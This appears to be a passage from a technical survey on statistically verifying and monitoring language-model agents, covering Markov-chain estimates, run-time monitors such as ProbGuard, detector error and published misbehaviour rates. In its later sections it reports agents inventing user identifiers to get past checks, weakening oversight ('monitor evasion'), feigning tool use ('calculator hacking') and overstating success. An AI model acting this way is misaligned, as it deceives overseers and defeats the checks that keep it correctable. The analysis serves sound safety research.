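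*Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) replaces the worst starting state with an average over starting states. This can mislead a tester who cares about a rare state. Agent B's average distance from its steady state, weighted by long-run shares, is never more than about 0.02, so it counts as mixed immediately with a threshold of 1/4. It takes about 3,000 steps to mix with a threshold of 0.001.

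### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking uses sampled runs to estimate whether a system has a formal property, and gives a confidence level for the result. If the property has a deadline, the tester can run the system until then. A limit on the long-run share of time in flagged states has no deadline, so the tester needs another way to decide when to stop.

Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, find one by assuming a known lower bound q on every nonzero transition probability in a Markov chain. Their method for long-run averages works as follows:

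1. Run the chain and note the set of states that it currently seems confined to.
2. Keep going until the chain has visited each state in the set often enough. If an exit exists, the chain misses it on k visits with probability at most (1 − q)ᵏ. For q = 0.01, 500 visits give a confidence of over 99% that the set is a recurrent class.
3. If the chain leaves the set, start again with a new set and a stricter test, so that the total risk of a false detection stays below the chosen level.
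4. Count transitions inside the class until the estimated probabilities are precise enough, then compute the long-run average from them.

Repeating this over many runs accounts for chains with several recurrent classes. The number of visits depends on q and the size of the class the chain settles in, not the size of the whole chain. In tests on the simpler question of whether a run ever reaches a target, the method handled a communication protocol with 40 million states in 20 seconds, while PRISM's ordinary numerical method timed out.

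Step 4 needs many samples because the method uses a worst-case formula for how errors in the transition probabilities affect the average. For agent A, an error of at most 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence requires about 46 trillion visits to each state. Estimating the share directly takes about 188,000 steps to reach a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, but provides no worst-case guarantee.

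Agarwal, Guha and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking of Mean Payoff in Discrete- and Continuous-Time MDP*, call such numbers astronomical even for chains with a handful of states. They give the first probably approximately correct (PAC) algorithm for long-run averages in MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, meaning that its answer is within a chosen error of the true value with a chosen confidence. Like Daca and colleagues, they assume only a lower bound on the transition probabilities. Their algorithm finds the highest average that any policy can achieve. If flagged states have a reward of 1 and all other states 0, an upper bound on this average also limits the share of time that any policy spends in flagged states.

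The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each transition and samples further where more data could change the answer. It uses these intervals to compute upper and lower bounds on the average. It assigns any probability that the data can't account for to an imaginary best outcome for the upper bound and an imaginary worst outcome for the lower bound. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid interval, though perhaps a wide one.

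Agarwal and colleagues ran the method on 15 benchmark MDPs, with a target error of 0.01, a confidence of 90% and a limit of 30 minutes. The bounds came within 0.1 of the true value on nine benchmarks, but only three runs reached the target in time, all on models with at most eight states. The two benchmarks with a true value of 0 are the most similar to the task of confirming a small flagged share.

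| Benchmark | States | Upper bound, cautious version | Upper bound, faster version | Time, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| virus | 809 | 53% | 0.8% | 273 s |
| blackjack | 3,829 | 30% | 0.6% | 92 s |

The faster version treats the next states observed after enough visits as the complete set. It converged on all 15 benchmarks within about ten minutes, but its confidence is lower because an unlikely transition may not have appeared yet. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.05, the chance that a given one doesn't appear in 200 visits is at most about 0.00004. Agent B's smallest transition probability is 0.00001, so a state with such a transition needs about 460,000 visits for a 99% chance of observing it. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer assumes too high a lower bound on the transition probabilities.

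### How errors in the model change the share

A designer may estimate transition probabilities from data, such as an agent's logs, and then compute the share from the balance equations. Small errors in these probabilities can greatly change the computed share. If agent B's entry probability is 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, its share rises from 1% to 1.98%. Adding the same 0.00001 to agent A's entry probability raises its share only to 1.01%.

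The derivative of a/(a + b) with respect to a is b/(a + b)², which is 9.9 for agent A and 990 for agent B. Small errors in a therefore have a hundred times the effect on agent B. Slow mixing both increases this sensitivity and lengthens tests because each entry adds about a thousand flagged steps.

*Verifying the long-run behavior of probabilistic system models* (Llerena, Böhme and colleagues, 2018) computes upper and lower bounds on a long-run probability when the transition probabilities are uncertain. One example is a safety-critical system that should accept a person's abort command at any time with high enough probability. A model checker may confirm this for the estimated transition probabilities even though the real system does not meet the requirement. The analysis makes no assumption about how errors in the estimates are distributed, but it is asymptotic and meant for small errors.

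Whether an error counts as small depends on the agent. An error of 0.001 in a is small for most purposes, but it would raise agent B's share to about 50%, and the derivative would give an impossible 100%. For a two-state agent, the designer can avoid this approximation by putting the highest plausible a and the lowest plausible b into a/(a + b).

### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Very rare events usually don't occur during testing. As a rule of thumb, n steps without an event show with 95% confidence that its probability per step is at most 3/n. To support the entry limit of 0.00000001 from the section on avoidance bounds, a tester would need about 300 million normal steps without a flag. At ten seconds per step, this would take 95 years with one agent or 35 days with a thousand copies. Short parallel runs do work here, because every normal step of a two-state agent tests the entry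 probability a equally well.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. By the same rule of thumb, confirming a limit of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that, with little other evidence about a system, a period without failure gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failure.

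Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to extrapolate from test prompts to a much larger set. A prompt can have a small chance of producing a bad output even if it hasn't yet done so. They estimate this chance for each test prompt, take the ten highest values and transform them so that they should lie on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They then extend the line to predict the highest chance in the larger set.

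When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Knowing a probability within a factor of ten is valuable for an event expected once in a billion prompts, but not for checking a 1% limit, because the true share could be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

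Other methods make the rare event more common during testing and then correct for it:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling. It alters a model's internal activations so that harmful outputs become more likely. Each harmful output then counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model is to produce it.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, multiply the probabilities of a series of increasingly severe events, each given the one before. Four stages with a probability of 0.1 each, for example, give 0.0001. Their method needs as few as 200 evaluations, but its prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

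*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, rather than changing the test, so that a fixed extrapolation method predicts the model's highest risk scores more accurately. A score influences training only if that would lower the risk on its task.

All of this work treats prompts or tasks as separate draws, so it can estimate how often a failure begins, which corresponds to *a*, but not how long an agent then stays in a flagged state. To estimate the long-run share of time in flagged states, a tester still needs runs long enough to contain whole flagged episodes.

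### When the agent or its users change

Every calculation so far assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same. Suppose agent A's entry probability doubles halfway through a million-step deployment, perhaps because new users give it riskier tasks. Its flagged share is then about 1% in the first half and 1.98% in the second. The share over the whole deployment is about 1.5%, which doesn't match the share in either half.

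To detect the change from observed shares alone, with a difference of three standard errors, the tester needs about 52,000 steps before the change and 52,000 after it. For agent B, detecting a doubled entry probability takes about 5.5 million steps on each side, or 1.7 years per side at ten seconds per step. The betting monitor from the previous section is quicker because it compares entries directly with a stated limit, but it typically takes about three months for agent B. If the developer replaces B's underlying model every two months, neither method is likely to finish before the model is replaced.

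A designer can sometimes include the changes in the model. If an agent's users alternate between two groups, the state can record which group is active, and the larger chain again has fixed probabilities. But that chain can't mix faster than the groups alternate. If each group stays for six months, a one-month test measures the share for only one group, and its standard error doesn't reflect how the other group's share might differ. The drift rule from the previous section allows changes without recording them in the state, as long as its inequality holds at every step.

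In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured how well a developer can forecast a new model's misbehaviour. At OpenAI, they took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same measurements to real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

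For GPT-5.4, these forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts had the smaller error in 8. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

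Rates of misbehaviour also changed while a model was in use. For the median category, they varied more within a single deployment than from one deployment to the next, although updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events and seasonal habits among the reasons past traffic may not resemble future traffic. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and note that attackers may adapt to the model. A longer test doesn't help with such changes and gives them more time to happen.

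## Monitoring language-model agents at work

Monitoring an agent at work can reveal changes that occur after testing. The first difficulty with a language-model agent is defining a state. The agent's next action depends on a transcript that may be thousands of words long, and on files, web pages and accounts that the agent keeps changing. The full state almost never occurs twice, so there are almost no repeated transitions from which to estimate probabilities.

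### From a transcript to a few symbolic states

The usual remedy is to choose a few yes-or-no questions about the situation, called predicates, and record only the answers. Each combination of answers is one symbolic state. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three predicates are enough: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for ten minutes. These give at most eight symbolic states.

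To check a software agent with temporal logic, someone first has to extract the relevant information from text. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this for the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, by converting an agent's natural-language run into a trace of typed events that existing temporal-logic tools can check. This conversion is the paper's main contribution, and the method uses no probabilities.

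### How ProbGuard works

ProbGuard is a monitor that predicts violations from a learned Markov chain. It works in four steps.

1. An expert defines the unsafe states, the predicates and the transitions that are physically possible. This took about 200 lines of code for household agents and 250 for cars.
2. Before deployment, the agent performs its task many times. ProbGuard converts each run into symbolic states and counts the moves between them.
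3. The model checker PRISM computes P=? ( G ¬unsafe ) for the learned chain, which is the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one.
4. At run time, ProbGuard compares this probability with a threshold θ. If it is lower, ProbGuard can stop the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

In one example, the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold θ of 0.9, so the agent receives a warning that names the rule, the current state and the risky transition. It can then turn off the stove before leaving.

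The chain's transition probabilities come from a smoothed count. If the runs contain nᵢ moves out of state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to state j, the estimate is

(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the number of states that can possibly follow i. A possible move that never occurred therefore still gets a small positive probability.

The query suits tasks that end, but Agent A is certain to be flagged eventually, so ProbGuard would intervene at every step for any positive θ. Monitoring such an agent requires a formula with a deadline, which Wang and colleagues also allow.

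### Household and driving tests

The latest version of the paper, for a software engineering conference in October 2026, tests ProbGuard in two simulated domains. The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old language model. Wang and colleagues learned each task's chain from 30 runs.

| Response | θ | Unsafe rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
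| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at θ = 0.9 prevented almost 94% of the unsafe outcomes but left nine tasks in ten unfinished. Warnings preserved most of the completed tasks, but about one outcome in seven was still unsafe. Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with AgentSpec, which checks hand-written rules after each action. ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer language-model tokens, but this comparison concerns token use and set-up effort, so it doesn't show which monitor is safer.

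The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written logic and contains no language model. They covered seven scenarios, with rules such as stopping for a red light and avoiding collisions. For rules with a deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the symbolic state.

At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its longest average warning came 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios, however, the average warning came less than a second before the violation. The false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, so the longest warning at θ = 0.7, 38.66 seconds, has little practical value.

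The baseline was REDriver, which measures how close signals such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. REDriver at its strictest setting warned earlier than ProbGuard did at θ = 0.3 in three scenarios, later in two and at the same time in two. ProbGuard looks much better at higher thresholds, but it also raises false alarms there.

ProbGuard has a statistical guarantee for the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but the tested chains don't qualify for it. The driving chains would need 185 to 1,016 runs each to be within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence, and the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 for a stronger version of the guarantee. An error of 0.1 is far too large for checking a 1% limit. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 10,000 times as many runs, because the number of runs grows roughly with the inverse square of the error.

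The driving chains also resemble agent B. They stay in the same symbolic state with probability above 99.9%, and their moves between states have probabilities below 0.00001. With smoothing, this persistence makes the stronger guarantee impractical, so Wang and colleagues give it up and use unsmoothed frequencies for driving.

### Models learned while the agent works

ProbGuard doesn't update its chain after deployment. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a monitor that learns an MDP during use. The actions are the agent's tool calls, and the transition probabilities give the likelihood of each outcome. For example, running a test suite may lead to a state where the tests have passed, failed or timed out. After each batch of new observations, the model checker Storm recomputes quantities such as the highest probability of success and the lowest expected number of steps to completion.

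Koohestani applies AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs with 14 tools. The agent's states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". If the expected number of steps becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop and an operator can end the run. This is a proof of concept. Koohestani does not measure whether the monitor makes the agent safer, and developers have to define the states by hand.

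*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the states from recorded runs instead. It builds a decision tree that splits situations by whichever predicate, such as whether the agent has written a file yet, best predicts the next tool call. Each leaf of the tree is a symbolic state. A designer who wants to limit the time an agent spends in flagged states would have to make the flag one of the splits, because the tree could otherwise group a flagged situation with an unflagged one that leads to the same tool call.

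In a test with 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 altered ones, TriCEGAR detected runs of abnormal length and runs with an abnormal ratio of reading to writing, but it also raised many false alarms about ratios. The program does not yet include the planned step for refining states that are too coarse.

Both monitors can warn too late because they compute best-case bounds. In an MDP, the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure are both calculated for the most favourable choice of tools. If one tool always works and another always fails, the lowest probability of failure is 0, even if the agent always picks the second. A cautious monitor would use the highest probability of failure, or assume the agent keeps choosing tools at the frequencies observed so far.

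### The 2026 survey

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. Only one, ProbGuard, has a probabilistic foundation. The review mentions AgentGuard as a second example from outside the 38 studies. It lists probabilistic specification among ten open problems because fixed yes-or-no requirements fit random behaviour poorly. It also finds that run-time monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Those guarantees therefore do not cover a limit on the long-run share of time an agent spends in flagged states.

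Translating a requirement into formal language is also error-prone. On one benchmark of planning problems, language models' translations had the right meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. A limit on the share of time an agent spends in flagged states needs only a short formula, so most of the risk lies in translating a phrase such as "acting without permission" into predicates.

In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, interventions blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safe and correct. The agents invented user identifiers to get past checks or found other unsafe routes. A chain learned from runs without a monitor may therefore describe the monitored agent inaccurately. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from a single study.

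### Asking the learned chain for a long-run share

None of these monitors computes a long-run share, but a designer could put the steady-state query S=? ( flagged ) to the same kind of chain. Suppose the household agent's runs give these probabilities:

| Symbolic state | Stays | Moves | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stove off | 80% | 20% to kitchen | 55.6% |
| Kitchen, stove on | 60% | 30% to stove off, 10% to away | 37.0% |
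| Away, under 10 minutes | 40% | 50% to kitchen, 10% to away too long | 6.2% |
| Away too long (flagged) | 50% | 50% to kitchen | 1.2% |

The balance equations give the last column. The agent slightly exceeds a 1% limit on time spent in flagged states, and from every state the probability that it is eventually flagged is 1.

A limit on the share of time an agent spends in a flagged state works only if the agent can leave that state. In ProbGuard's Markov chains for driving, a violation is permanent, so a query for the long-run share of time spent in violation would return the probability of ever committing one. The recorded runs would have to continue after a violation to show how the agent recovers.

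The designer also has to connect the end of each task to the start of the next, with each kind of task occurring as often as it does in real use. The long-run share of flagged steps is then the average number of flagged steps per task divided by the average number of steps per task. Safety benchmarks deliberately contain many hazards, so a share computed from them would not apply to ordinary work.

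If the recorded tasks are joined end to end, with the last one leading back to the first, the query on an unsmoothed chain with one recurrent class adds nothing to a simple count. Each state then has as many arrivals as departures. Write nᵢ for the number of visits to state i and N for the total number of steps. The shares nᵢ/N satisfy the balance equations, because

Σ (nᵢ/N) · (nᵢⱼ/nᵢ) = Σ nᵢⱼ/N = nⱼ/N, with the sums over all states i.

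The query therefore returns the exact fraction of recorded steps that were flagged, even if the symbolic states omit something important, such as the agent's instructions.

The designer can use the chain to predict the effect of a change. If a warning cuts the probability of staying away too long from 10% to 5%, and the agent otherwise behaves as before, the flagged share falls to about 0.7%. This prediction assumes, as ProbGuard's own query does, that the next move depends only on the symbolic state. In the table above, an agent that has been away for nine minutes has the same chance of exceeding the limit as one that left a minute ago, because both are in the same symbolic state. Recording the minutes would fix this, but there would be more states and fewer observations of each.

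Thirty runs may contain too few of the moves that most affect the result. If the 10% in the third row came from 5 moves in 50 visits, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 22%. The long-run share of flagged time could then be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.2%, even if all the other probabilities were exact. Smoothing can also add flagged time that nobody observed. If none of the 50 visits had led to the flagged state, the smoothed probability would be 1/53, which would add about 0.3%.

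For an MDP such as AgentGuard's, the designer must either specify how the agent chooses its tools or use the frequency linear program to find the highest flagged share that any choice of tools could produce. In both cases, a model that keeps all its old counts mixes the agent's past and present behaviour, so the designer has to discard or discount old data after a change.

### When the detector makes mistakes

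So far, every flag has been correct. In practice, a program or another language model often decides which steps deserve one. Suppose that an agent is truly in flagged states at 5% of its steps, and the detector misses 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. The measured share is

0.05 · 0.10 + 0.95 · 0.005 = 0.00975,

or about 0.98%. The agent passes a 1% limit with five times the permitted flagged time, and a longer test would only make the wrong figure more precise.

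| True share | Measured, if the detector catches 10% | Measured, if it catches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 1.40% |
| 5% | 0.98% | 4.98% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 9.45% |

When the true share is 1%, the better detector makes the opposite mistake and fails an agent that meets the limit, because false alarms add almost half a percentage point to the measured share.

If the designer knows the detector's catch rate d and its false-alarm rate f, the true share follows from the measured share m:

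true share = (m − f) / (d − f).

With a catch rate d = 0.10 and a false-alarm rate f = 0.005, the correction converts a measured share of 0.975% into the true share of 5%. The correction is very sensitive when d is low. If d were really 0.05, the same measurement would mean a true share of 10.6%. To enforce a true limit of 1% with this detector, the designer would have to cap the measured share at 0.595%, though false alarms alone would produce 0.5% for a perfect agent. Estimating f with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points would take about 124,000 hand-checked unflagged steps.

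Errors also hide how long flagged blocks last. If the poor detector misses steps independently, agent A's ten-step episodes look like isolated flags of about one step each. For agent B, independent misses would still leave about a hundred flags in a block of a thousand steps, which an operator would notice. But a detector that fails to recognise one kind of misconduct may miss the whole block.

Correlations between detector errors matter for guarantees about any single violation. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the probability of a policy violation that hold however the errors are correlated. For example, if a leak requires two detectors to fail and each fails 10% of the time, the probability of a leak is 1% if the failures are independent but can be as high as 10% otherwise. Correlations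 don't change the expected share of missed steps, because the expected total is the sum of the expected values for each step. They do change the spread around that average, so a satisfaction bound is harder to check than an expectation bound.

### Published rates from real use

Published figures on misbehaving agents mostly count sessions or transcripts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post by researchers, covers 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from the public dataset SWE-chat and from their own work. Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of "monitor evasion", in which the agent weakened review or oversight without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overstated success. One agent, for instance, recorded product decisions that the user had never made.

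The language model Opus 5 judged each session by a detailed rubric, and a second model challenged every case it rated severe. The researchers designed this procedure mainly to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so it may have missed some cases that were severe.

The 1.9% is the share of sessions with at least one severe case, which makes it closer to an avoidance bound than to a share of time. If every session had 200 steps and the misconduct took four steps in each affected session, the flagged share of steps would be 0.038%. If the misconduct instead lasted for half of each affected session, that share would be 0.95%, with the same session rate.

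Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a much larger count. It searched about 481 million of its own transcripts after discovering that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been involved in a fourth cybersecurity incident. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The review found the four known incidents again.

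This 1.9% is the share of transcripts with possible internet access, which is often harmless, and is unrelated to the 1.9% of coding sessions. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would not give a rate for working agents, since the search drew largely on safety tests, training environments and logs of subsidiary agents. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues measured real use, but its rates come from samples of conversations and don't give the fraction of an agent's working steps that were flagged.

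As of October 2026, no developer or public institute appears to have published the fraction of time that a deployed language-model agent spends in flagged states, and no deployed agent appears to be subject to a limit on that fraction over the long run.
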